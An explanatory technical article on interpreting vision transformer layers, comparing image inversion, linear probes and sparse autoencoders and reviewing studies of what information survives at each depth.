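# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders for explaining vision transformer layers, compared with image inversion

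## What is inside a vision transformer layer, and how can it be explained?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and updates those vectors through a stack of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) applied the transformer design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Training sets the network's weights, and nobody programs what the vectors mean, so each layer outputs a long list of numbers without labels.

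Researchers explain the numbers inside a vision transformer layer in three main ways. They reconstruct the image from them (image inversion), train simple classifiers on them (linear probes), or split them into many directions that are each rarely active (dictionary learning, today mostly done with sparse autoencoders, or SAEs).

### From pixels to tokens

The model ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The B stands for the Base size and the 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, the width that the Base model keeps through all its layers. (The two figures match by coincidence, since the Large model maps the same patches to 1,024 numbers.) The network then adds a learned position embedding to each vector, one for each place in the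 grid, because the later computation would not otherwise depend on where each patch was.

The resulting vectors are the patch tokens. The model adds one more vector, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which starts out the same for every image and collects information from the patches as it passes through the network. In the original design, the final classifier receives only the CLS token.

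A layer of ViT-B/16 holds 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 151,296 numbers in all, slightly more than the 150,528 in the input photograph. By count alone, the layer could hold the whole picture, while the CLS token could hold about 1/200 of it.

Some newer models also have register tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced odd spots in the attention maps of large ViTs to a few patch tokens with abnormally long vectors, mostly in plain background areas. They think the network reuses these tokens to store information about the whole image and drops what the tokens held about their own patches. To remedy this, they added spare tokens, usually four, which enter alongside the CLS token and are discarded at the output. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gives a way to add such tokens to a finished model without retraining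 it. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises the possibility that registers also change what the CLS token contains, since it can now draw global information from them instead of from the patches. A claim about "layer 8" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tokens it concerns.

### What a block adds

The tokens pass through 12 blocks, and each block makes two additions:

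z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + feedforward(norm(z′))

Here z stands for all the tokens, and "norm" is layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each block of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers from every token: the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies a softmax function to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of all the values. A final matrix combines the 12 heads' outputs into 768 numbers. The token for the dog's ear can therefore receive information from the token for its muzzle, or from the far corner of the lawn, in a single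 step.

The feed-forward module processes each token separately, so what it adds to the ear's token depends only on that token. It expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and reduces the result to 768 numbers again.

The attention and feed-forward modules each add to the token's vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They were describing language models, but Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt wrote out the same sum for an image model in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). After block 12, a token's vector equals its starting vector plus 12 attention outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. Whatever an early block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

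An activation is the vector that a token has at some point along this path. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov et al., 2026) distinguishes eight operations inside a single block, each with its own output. Researchers usually take the last output, which is the residual stream after the feed-forward module has added its result, and an unqualified "layer 6" means that point in block 6.

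### What the network learned to do

Two ViTs with identical wiring can hold very different activations, depending on the task that shaped their weights. Later comparisons involve these kinds of training:

- Supervised classification: the network learns to assign each image to one class from a fixed list. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in 21,000 classes, among other collections.
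- CLIP: an image encoder and a text encoder learn together from 400 million image–text pairs, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Training pulls an image's vector towards the vector of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch.
- SigLIP: Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, kept the matching task but scored every image–text pair on its own, as a match or a mismatch, without the comparison across the batch.
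- DINOv2: training uses neither labels nor text, which makes it self-supervised. In the method of *DINOv2* (2023), a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a moving average of the student's. One part of the objective compares CLS tokens. For the other part, the trainers hide some patches from the student, which must match the teacher's outputs at those places.
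- Masked or generative pretraining: the network learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, or to predict the image piece by piece.

These categories overlap a little, since DINOv2's patch objective also relies on masking, though its target is the teacher's output rather than the missing pixels. DINOv2 takes its image-level objective from DINO and its patch-level objective from iBOT, both earlier methods. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the successor, DINOv3, keeps both objectives.

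### Why single neurons explain little

There is no reason to expect that each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream can be explained on its own. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that takes its input from the stream or adds to it, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates (layer normalisation needs some extra adjustments). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a space has no privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for spaces that have one. The 3,072 numbers in the middle of the feed-forward module form such a space, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

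Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an older convolutional image network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property that these might share and found none. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single recognisable concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to analyse. If a neuron that responds to five concepts feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 relations that nobody can examine separately.

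The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how this can work with a small model that has to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occur often, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 90% of the time, the model keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

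Superposition makes concepts interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a concept that is active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A nonlinear unit with a threshold can filter out this weak signal. But if two concepts with one direction between them are active at once, the middle direction registers 0.62 even though its concept is absent, while the two active concepts register only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works best when concepts are sparse, so that such coincidences are rare. It also works better in high dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

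Behind this picture stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present, each scaled by its strength:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first concept and x₁ is its strength in this image. Only this last step is linear, and working out from pixels whether a dog is present may take any amount of nonlinear computation. The main argument for the hypothesis is that neural networks consist largely of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

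*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements of the hypothesis in the form that SAE research relies on. There must be many more directions than dimensions, the directions must be close to perpendicular, and each activation must use only a few of them. The paper cautions that a set of directions can meet all these conditions without any person recognising a concept in them.

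Others doubt that each concept corresponds to a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that single directions can only partly explain a nonlinear network. A concept might also need several dimensions, or lie along a curved surface. How much this threatens the methods depends partly on what counts as a concept, which the literature defines loosely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They lean towards the last, though they concede that it is slightly circular.

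The word "feature" is ambiguous. Papers on inversion use it for the whole activation, papers on superposition use it for a concept, and papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use it for a hidden unit of the autoencoder. "Activation", "concept" and "SAE feature" are less ambiguous terms.

### Three ways to question the same activation

Let h be the activation of the dog photograph at some layer, either one token's vector or the vectors of all the tokens together.

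Inversion tries to recover an image from h. One method uses an optimiser to adjust the pixels of a trial image until the network produces nearly the same h. Another uses a decoder, a second network trained to map activations back to images. Inversion needs no predefined list of concepts and no assumption about directions, but a person still has to judge what has survived in the image and describe it, for example that the dog is sharp but the lawn is a green smear.

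A linear probe tests whether a property the researcher has chosen in advance can be read linearly from h. For a yes-or-no property such as "contains a dog", the probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and predicts yes if the result is above zero. The researcher trains the weights w and the constant b on images labeled for the property, while the ViT stays fixed. The researcher then gets a score on new images and a direction w. A probe assumes much less than the full linear representation hypothesis, since only the one property has to correspond to a direction, but it provides no information about properties that nobody has labeled.

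An SAE is used to find the recurring directions that make up h. Training it requires no labels but a great many activations. Patch tokens are a plentiful source, since ViT-B/16 produces almost two million patch activations from 10,000 images, compared with 10,000 CLS activations. The SAE learns one dictionary of directions for the whole collection and, for any single h, lists the few that are active and their strengths. For the dog photograph, the list might include a direction that also fires on other dogs and another that fires on grass. The directions are unnamed, so someone has to look at the images that activate each one and decide what, if anything, they have in common. Of the three methods, the SAE relies most on the linear representation hypothesis, because it treats the entire activation as a sparse sum of directions.

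### Present, readable, used

A statement such as "layer 8 encodes depth" or "the model knows where the dog is" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest meaning is that the information is present, so some function of h, however complicated, could recover it. By this standard, the raw pixels already contain almost anything one could want to know about a photograph, including a dog's breed. Each block computes its output only from the previous block's tokens, so the full set of tokens can lose information about the image from layer to layer but can never gain any. A single token can gain information because attention brings in content from the others. Inversion bears most directly on whether information is present, but a trained decoder may fill in plausible details, such as grass, that are not encoded in h.

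Information is readable when a simple function, which in this field nearly always means a linear one, can recover it. Linear probes measure this readability. A representation h can contain information that isn't readable. For example, if one direction in h marks dogs and another marks grass, then h determines whether a picture contains exactly one of the two, but no weighted sum with a single threshold can identify those pictures correctly. The full set of tokens can't gain information about the image with depth, but the information it holds can become more readable, and much of what a network does may be making information readable.

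The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information in h were different. A probe might recover the colour cast of a photograph from an activation even though the classifier's answer never depends on it. Later blocks can also use information that no linear probe would find, because they are nonlinear.

To determine whether the model uses something, a researcher has to intervene in the network, because a good reconstruction, a high probe score or a clear SAE feature is not enough to establish this. In steering, the researcher changes an activation along a chosen direction and observes the output. In mean-ablation, which Gandelsman and colleagues applied to CLIP, the researcher replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images and measures how far accuracy falls. Their version replaces only the component's direct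 contribution to the final sum, not its effects through later layers, so a component could matter a good deal even if ablating it hardly reduces accuracy.

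## What does reconstructing the image from a layer show?

The two main algorithms for image inversion, searching for a matching image and training a decoder, date from before the ViT, when convolutional networks were the dominant kind of image network. Researchers have since applied both to transformers.

### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi set out the search in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). Let Φ(x) stand for the activations that a layer produces for an image x, and let h be the activations of the photograph under study. The method looks for the image x that minimises

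d(Φ(x), h) + λR(x)

The first term is the distance between the two sets of activations, usually their squared difference. R is a regulariser, a penalty on images that do not look like photographs, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised extreme pixel values and large differences between neighbouring pixels (the second penalty is called total variation). Without a regulariser, the search tends to fill the image with fine-grained noise.

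The search starts from a random image. At each step, the frozen network computes the image's activations, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the loss, and the optimiser adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the loss. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) used 10,000 steps for each reconstruction.

Many different images can produce nearly the same activations, so the distance term does not determine which one the search returns. That depends on the random start, the regulariser and the path of the optimiser. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes this the main objection to the method and illustrates it with three searches from different starts, which match the target activations about equally well but resemble the source photograph only weakly. This is weak evidence because it comes from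 a preprint by a single independent researcher who contrasts the older method with a new one. But the objection holds without the experiment, because a function that sends many images to the same activations has no unique inverse. Shu's own method selects an image by also using the network's derivatives at the original photograph. Its output therefore depends on the photograph as well as on h, so it cannot establish what h alone contains.

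The ambiguity is sometimes informative. If two images that look different give exactly the same activations, the layer has dropped whatever distinguishes them.

Activation maximisation is a related search for the image that makes one chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, with no photograph to match. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) produced such images for ViTs. If the image is full of dog ears, the unit responds strongly to dog ears. The image doesn't show whether the layer has kept the colour or position of the ears in a particular photograph, which is what inversion tests.

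### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a trained decoder in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016). They ran images through AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, and collected the activations h at one layer. They then trained a decoder D to reconstruct each image x from its activations, minimising the squared error ‖x − D(h)‖² averaged over the training set. Reconstructing a new image takes one pass through D instead of thousands of search steps, but each layer needs its own decoder. Their reconstructions showed that colour and spatial information survive through AlexNet's layers.

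A decoder trained like this does not try to find one image that matches h. For a fixed h, let m be the average of all the images that could have produced it, weighted by how common they are. The expected error of any output d then splits into two parts:

E‖x − d‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − d‖²

Only the second part depends on d, and it is zero when d equals m, so the ideal decoder outputs the average. Suppose a layer records that a car is present but not its colour, and half the cars in the training set are red and half are blue. The best output is a purple car, even if no training image contained one. If a layer has lost only the exact positions of small things, such as blades of grass, the average is blurry.

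*VFMF* (Boduljak, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in a related task, predicting activations for future video frames. A regression model trained with squared error predicts roughly the mean of the possible futures, and its predictions are blurrier when it is given fewer earlier frames.

A blurry picture could also come from a weak decoder. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, tested this by adding a reconstruction loss, at several strengths, to the vision network's training objective. As they gave reconstruction more weight, the rebuilt images became sharper and the network did worse at its original task. The decoder's design stayed the same, so it can render detail when the activations contain it. Much of the blur from an ordinary network must therefore arise because its activations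 have lost detail or made it hard to recover.

Other losses give sharper pictures. For activations of DINO, the self-supervised family that includes DINOv2, Boduljak and colleagues trained a decoder on absolute pixel error together with LPIPS, a score that compares two images by the activations they cause in another trained network. They used the decoder to gauge how much information was lost when activations were compressed and expanded again. The decoded images were blurry after compression by principal component analysis, while a learned compression preserved much more. A sharper picture is not necessarily more faithful, because a loss that rewards realistic texture encourages the decoder to add some. Where h does not determine the texture, the decoder can only base it on the photographs it saw in training.

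The choice of score also matters. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) uses the two older algorithms as baselines for inverting the deepest layers of four convolutional networks. On ImageNet, the search reached a structural similarity of 0.06 to 0.09 and the trained decoder 0.12 to 0.19, where 1 means identical images. Both results are poor, but Shu was proposing a rival method and so had an interest in poor baselines. A test on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel images that Shu enlarged to 224 pixels, is more useful. The trained decoder beat Shu's method by 0.60 to 0.33 at 224 pixels, but lost by 0.28 to 0.44 when the same outputs were shrunk back to 32 pixels.

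### How much survives to the last block

Rathjens and colleagues split the vision network into stages and trained one inverse module per stage, instead of a separate decoder for each. Each module learns to recover its stage's input from the output, again with squared error, and the modules then run in reverse order back to the pixels. For a network with p parameters in n equal stages, separate decoders for all the stages need about p(n + 1)/2 parameters in total, while the modules need p.

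ViT-B/16 was split into two stages, the patch embedding and the encoder, which contains all 12 blocks. The saving is negligible (86 million parameters against 87 million) because nearly the whole network is in the second stage. The inverse encoder is also a stack of 12 transformer blocks and takes in all 197 tokens, including the CLS token. A small convolutional network then turns the recovered patch embeddings into pixels. The patch embedding is linear and has an exact inverse, but that inverse magnifies small errors so much that a trained inverse works better.

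Rathjens and colleagues measured classification accuracy on reconstructed images from ImageNet's validation set to see how much recognisable content the reconstructions preserve. They also trained older-style end-to-end decoders, which go directly from a stage to the pixels. Besides the ViT, they inverted DeiT III and Swin. DeiT III has the same architecture as the ViT but was trained with a different recipe and less data. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. The table's count of numbers per image is calculated from the size of each layer.

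| Network and stage | Numbers per image | Accuracy, modular | Accuracy, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, patch embedding | 150,528 | 84% | same decoder |
| ViT, encoder output | 151,296 | 60% | 60% |
| DeiT III, patch embedding | 150,528 | 82% | same decoder |
| DeiT III, encoder output | 151,296 | 67% | 67% |
| Swin, patch embedding | 401,408 | 83% | same decoder |
| Swin, stage 1 | 401,408 | 83% | 84% |
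| Swin, stage 2 | 200,704 | 81% | 80% |
| Swin, stage 3 | 100,352 | 66% | 49% |
| Swin, stage 4 | 50,176 | 46% | 17% |

The ViT's classifier reaches 84% accuracy on the original photographs using the same encoder output from which the images are reconstructed, so the fall to 60% on the reconstructions doesn't show that the encoder loses class information. The 24 points are lost in converting that output back to pixels and in the second pass through a network that never trained on such blurry images. The reconstructions' pixel values are fairly close to the originals', with a mean squared error of 0.0094 for the modular decoder on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of about a tenth of the brightness range.

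The Swin rows show how much these accuracies depend on the decoder. Both decoders start from the same stage 4 activations, but the modular decoder's images score 46% and the end-to-end decoder's 17%, even though the end-to-end decoder has the lower pixel error (0.018 against 0.029). Rathjens and colleagues explain that the end-to-end decoder fills whatever it cannot determine with grey averages, which keep the error low but are unrecognisable, whereas each inverse module must produce something that resembles real activations at an intermediate stage. This pushes the modular decoder towards plausible content, so part of what makes its images more recognisable may come from the decoder rather than the activations.

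Swin's deeper layers also hold fewer numbers because it merges patches. Its stage 4 has a third as many as the input photograph, while the ViT keeps the full count to the end. But this count alone does not determine the scores. Swin's third stage holds fewer numbers than the ViT's encoder output, yet its reconstructions score higher than the ViT's with the modular decoder (66% against 60%) and lower with the end-to-end one (49% against 60%).

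DETR, an object detector that outputs labelled boxes, is unlike the other three networks. It passes the image through ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and then through a transformer encoder and decoder. Its reconstructions blur early and then change in content. For example, a man with a tie gains a suit, bollards disappear from a street, and a horse faces the other way. From the decoder onwards, the pixel error is larger than it would be if every reconstruction were the same grey average image, although recognisable objects remain. DETR's detection score on the reconstructions is of little help for comparing stages, because it is only 0.05 out of 1 at the first stage and can hardly fall further.

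These distortions correspond to the detector's errors. Rathjens and colleagues sorted 200 of DETR's errors by hand. In 92 of 100 missed detections, the object faded from the reconstructions stage by stage, and in 97 of 100 false detections, traits of the wrong class grew stronger.

Rathjens and colleagues conclude that DETR's convolutional front end, a ResNet, is a major reason its reconstructions keep much less detail than the ViT's, though they don't claim it is the only one. As they removed the ResNet's upper blocks, colours, shapes and orientations became steadily more faithful. Training set size does not seem to explain the difference, since DeiT III trained on far fewer images than the ViT and its reconstructions look similar. The task does not seem to explain it either, because DETR's reconstructions still drifted from the original images after the researchers retrained it as an image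 classifier. They have not tried putting a ViT behind the same ResNet.

### Real colours and expected colours

A decoder trained on many photographs can paint grass green whether or not h contains any information about green. One way to separate what comes from h from what the decoder learned in training is to give the network a picture that conflicts with that training. Rathjens and colleagues did this by recolouring single objects in photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines drawn around the objects. They used six recolourings: red, green, blue, two rotations of the colour wheel, and grey.

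The ViT's reconstructions kept the altered colours at both stages. For example, a stop sign recoloured green was still green in the reconstruction. The decoder had trained on ordinary photographs, so the green can only have come from the activations. The recolouring test is therefore much better evidence of what the ViT kept than the overall resemblance between its reconstructions and the original images.

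In DETR, the altered colours remained after the ResNet, faded in the encoder, and were almost gone in the decoder. Stop signs and buses shifted towards red, bears towards brown, and a grey giraffe turned yellow. Rathjens and colleagues measured this by comparing the reconstructions of the six versions of each picture with one another. For the ViT, the differences between versions stayed almost constant from input to output. For DETR, the differences shrank up to the encoder and grew again at the decoder, which the researchers attributed to distorted shapes.

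They read the drift as a sign that DETR represents objects by prototypes. But DETR's activations may instead contain little information about colour, and the inverse modules, which were trained on COCO, may fill in the colour that stop signs usually have there. In a control experiment, the stop signs and buses still turned red when structural similarity or LPIPS replaced the squared error of the last inverse module, so the loss function is an unlikely cause. However, all the versions were trained on the same photographs, so the control cannot show whether the red comes from the activations or the decoder. In either case, the decoder could not recover the true colour from DETR's later stages.

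A network can keep colour in its activations without using it, so Rathjens and colleagues also measured performance on entirely recoloured photographs. The ViT's accuracy on ImageNet fell, but DETR's detection score on COCO did not. This fits the reconstructions and means that the colour in the ViT's activations affects its answers. The result is weaker as a comparison of architectures, because the two networks were doing different tasks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many species and breeds that colour helps to tell apart, whereas COCO has about 90 broad categories.

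### Patches and depth

Attention can move information from any patch to any other, so after 12 blocks a patch token may hold little information about its own patch. Rathjens and colleagues tested this by replacing a random 20% of the tokens with identical noise. In the ViT's reconstructions, the noise appeared only in the corresponding squares and the rest of the picture was undamaged, even when they inserted the noise before the first block so that it passed through the whole encoder. In DETR, the standard decoder filled the affected squares with plausible content, and the damage was impossible to pick out.

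The ViT's patch tokens therefore mostly retain information about how their own patches look through the last layer. The abnormal background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in large ViTs would be exceptions, because they seem to lose information about their patches.

Rathjens and colleagues suspected that attention between patches matters less in a ViT than the CLS token's attention to patches. They removed attention between patches, so that only the feed-forward modules updated the patch tokens and only the CLS token gathered information from other tokens. After retraining on ImageNet, this network reached just under 70% accuracy, compared with 85% for an intact ViT retrained in a similar way. Both figures come from single runs. A ViT can evidently classify many images without attention between patches, but removing it lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

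The results so far cover only the two ends of the encoder. The residual stream has the same shape after every block, so Rathjens and colleagues also passed activations from intermediate blocks to their two existing inverse modules, without further training. Colour and shape remained visible at all depths in their examples. Image quality declined gradually with distance from the layer a module was trained on, and images from the patch-embedding module broke up into visible tiles. They give only examples for this test, without scores.

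The full set of tokens never gains information with depth, so block 6 holds at least as much as the final output. The encoder module does worse on block 6 because that block holds the information in a different form from the one the module learned. The decline under this module therefore doesn't show where information disappears. The slow change in quality shows how gradually the ViT changes the form of the information. Measuring what each block loses would require training a separate decoder at every depth.

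### Training objectives and a map that swaps colours

The amount of recoverable detail also depends on what the network was trained to do. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares SigLIP with its successor SigLIP2, which has the same architecture. SigLIP is trained only to match images with texts, while SigLIP2 is also trained on captioning, self-distillation and predicting masked content.

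Each encoder had its own decoder, made of four transformer blocks and a series of upsampling layers, which was trained on 115,000 COCO images to minimize squared error. A separate model, either CLIP or a large SigLIP2 model, then encoded each original and its reconstruction, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors was the score. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher with both scoring models and at all four image resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels.

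The statistical tests leave little doubt that there is a difference, though they do not measure its size. The cause is less certain because SigLIP2 adds several objectives at once, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one. SigLIP2 was also trained on multilingual data, while SigLIP was trained on the English part of the same collection. The judges score likeness by an image–text model's measure rather than by pixel accuracy. In a wider comparison, encoders with image-based objectives again did better than those trained only on matching texts. Some of the best encoders also used larger input images, and Allakhverdov and colleagues find that higher resolution alone improves the reconstructions.

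Their other experiment concerned the geometry of the activations. They swapped the red and blue channels of photographs and asked whether one linear map could make the corresponding change inside SigLIP2. Let f be the vector of a patch in the original photograph and f* the vector of the same patch after the swap. They looked for the matrix Q that minimises

Σ ‖Qf − f*‖², with QᵀQ = I

The sum runs over all the patches of 1,024 images. The condition makes Q orthogonal, so Q preserves lengths and angles. Since two swaps restore the photograph, they also required that applying Q twice change nothing. They then multiplied every patch vector of a new photograph by Q and decoded the result, using a decoder whose training had not involved the swap. In their examples, the output looks almost the same as the reconstruction of a photograph whose channels they had swapped directly.

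Q is orthogonal and its own inverse, so it either preserves or reverses each of its eigenvectors. Swapping red and blue in the pixels likewise preserves green and the sum of red and blue, but reverses the difference between red and blue. By analogy, the directions that Q reverses should be those in which SigLIP2 records the balance between red and blue. The two conditions force every eigenvalue of Q to be +1 or −1, so a fit without them gives better evidence. When Allakhverdov and colleagues allowed any linear map, its eigenvalues still clustered near those two values.

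They found linear maps for two more operations. One dims the blue channel. Applying it repeatedly behaves like gradually removing blue, and its eigenvalues are either 1 or smaller than 1 in magnitude, as the theory predicts. The other turns the activations of grey photographs into those of coloured ones. It works for grass, sky, trees and skin, whose colours vary little. This map depends on information about what a patch shows, which the activations contain in a form that a linear map can use. The green of grass comes from the image pairs used to fit the map, much as the red of DETR's stop signs may come from its decoder.

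All these results concern the last hidden state, the output of the final block. It is not known whether colour has the same simple geometry in earlier blocks. Allakhverdov and colleagues also rescaled every patch vector to length 1 before decoding, which removed any information stored in the vectors' lengths.

### Recovery from damaged activations

Inversion sometimes succeeds on activations that no photograph has ever produced. Onoo and colleagues took 64 ImageNet photographs, added random noise to their activations, and searched for images that matched the damaged values. They measured the damage by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy activations. The noise needed for a distance c has a variance of

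Var(h) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

so at a distance of 0.7 the noise has about ten times the variance of the signal. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, the search still returned images within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the originals.

Expanding the squared error shows why this is possible. With noise ε, the search minimises

‖Φ(x) − h − ε‖² = ‖Φ(x) − h‖² − 2ε·(Φ(x) − h) + ‖ε‖²

The last term does not depend on the image. The middle term is a sum of many random products, which largely cancel in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The noise therefore hardly changes how well any one candidate image compares with the others. A search over all possible pixel values can still find images that fit some of the noise, so the regulariser matters. Onoo and colleagues generated their images with a deep image prior, an untrained convolutional network whose structure favours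 smooth pictures. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels.

The prior removes some noise by itself. When Onoo and colleagues left out the vision network and added noise directly to the pixels, they could still recover the images up to an average distance of 0.32. That limit was 0.81 for the first layer of VGG19 and 0.11 for one of its last layers. The early layers therefore add a good deal of redundancy beyond what the prior provides.

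The evidence for transformers is less complete. Onoo and colleagues report similar recovery from the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and from the lower layers of CLIP, but they give these results only as curves and images. They ran the plain-pixel control only on VGG19, so it is unclear how much of the recovery in DINOv2 is due to the image prior.

With the larger of two CLIP models, the searches were unstable and often returned an image of a single colour, whatever the layer. The search must have failed, because CLIP matches images to texts very well. It could not do so if it had lost the picture near its first block, since later blocks receive only what earlier ones pass on.

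## How does a linear probe read a layer, and what does its score mean?

A linear probe gives a score for one chosen property, whereas image inversion gives a picture to judge by eye. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several convolutional networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring the temperature in many places at once.

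### Fitting a probe

A researcher who wants to know whether layer 8 encodes some property goes through these steps:

1. Freeze the ViT, run labelled images through it and store the activations. If the probe's training also changed the ViT's weights, the probe would alter the very thing it measures.
2. Choose the layer, the module inside the block and the token, so that each example becomes one vector h. For a property of the whole image, h can be the CLS token or the mean of the patch tokens. For a property that varies across the image, such as distance from the camera, every patch token is an example with its own label.
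3. Fit the probe's weights to the training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy or error on images that played no part in the fitting. All the patches of one photograph belong on the same side of this split, since they show the same scene.

For a choice among D classes, the probe outputs the probabilities

p = softmax(Wh + b)

and the fit minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(y), where y is the correct class. For a quantity such as depth, the probe outputs w·h + b and the fit minimises the average squared difference from the true value. With the 768 numbers of a ViT-B/16 token, a depth probe has 769 parameters and a probe for 1,000 classes has 769,000. Both losses are convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum, as the pixel search used for inversion can.

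### What else affects the score

Two researchers can get different scores from the same layer if they combine its tokens differently. Odonnat and colleagues used the CLS token in their study of modules inside the block. A larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), averaged the patch tokens instead, partly because some of its models have no CLS token. Averaging gives an object that fills a single patch a weight of only 1/196. Some researchers therefore use attentive probes, which learn how much weight to give each patch. These often score higher, but their readout is not linear.

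The width of h matters because a linear probe can separate more groupings of points in a larger space. In 768 dimensions, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 769 points, provided they are in general position. With 500 labelled images, a probe on the CLS token can therefore fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random. Only the score on new images is informative, and it depends on how many labels the researcher has and how strongly the fit penalises large weights. Width also complicates comparisons within a block. Activations in the middle of the feed-forward module often give high scores, but they have 3,072 dimensions, and Odonnat and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions help.

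Many researchers first standardise h so that each coordinate has the same spread. This hardly affects the score, but it matters to anyone who uses w as a direction in the original space. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that converting the weights back means dividing each one by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. The activations may therefore vary little along the resulting direction.

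### Why scores can rise with depth

By the data processing inequality, the full set of tokens can't gain information with depth. For a label Y and the tokens h₃ and h₈ after blocks 3 and 8, this means

I(Y; h₈) ≤ I(Y; h₃)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Yet probe scores often rise with depth. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, averaging each channel over all positions, and the error on ImageNet's classes fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The number of channels grew from 256 to 2,048 along the way, so part of the improvement may come from width. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

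The earlier example of dogs and grass shows how this is possible. Let the activation be h = (d, g), where d is 1 if a photograph contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and g is the same for grass, with all four combinations equally common. A linear probe on h can't reliably tell whether exactly one of the two is present. Now suppose the next feed-forward module adds a third number,

n = max(0, d + g − 1)

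which is 1 only if both are present. The sum d + g − 2n is then 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can get every photograph right. The module has added no information, since n follows from d and g.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition of information that captures this gain. Let V be the family of functions that an observer may use for predictions. The usable information in h about Y is

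I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any function in V can reach when given h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without h. If V contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information, which can't grow with depth. If V contains only linear maps followed by a softmax, usable information is what an ideally fitted linear probe measures, and it can grow with depth. For linear regression, it equals R², the share of variance explained, times the variance of the label.

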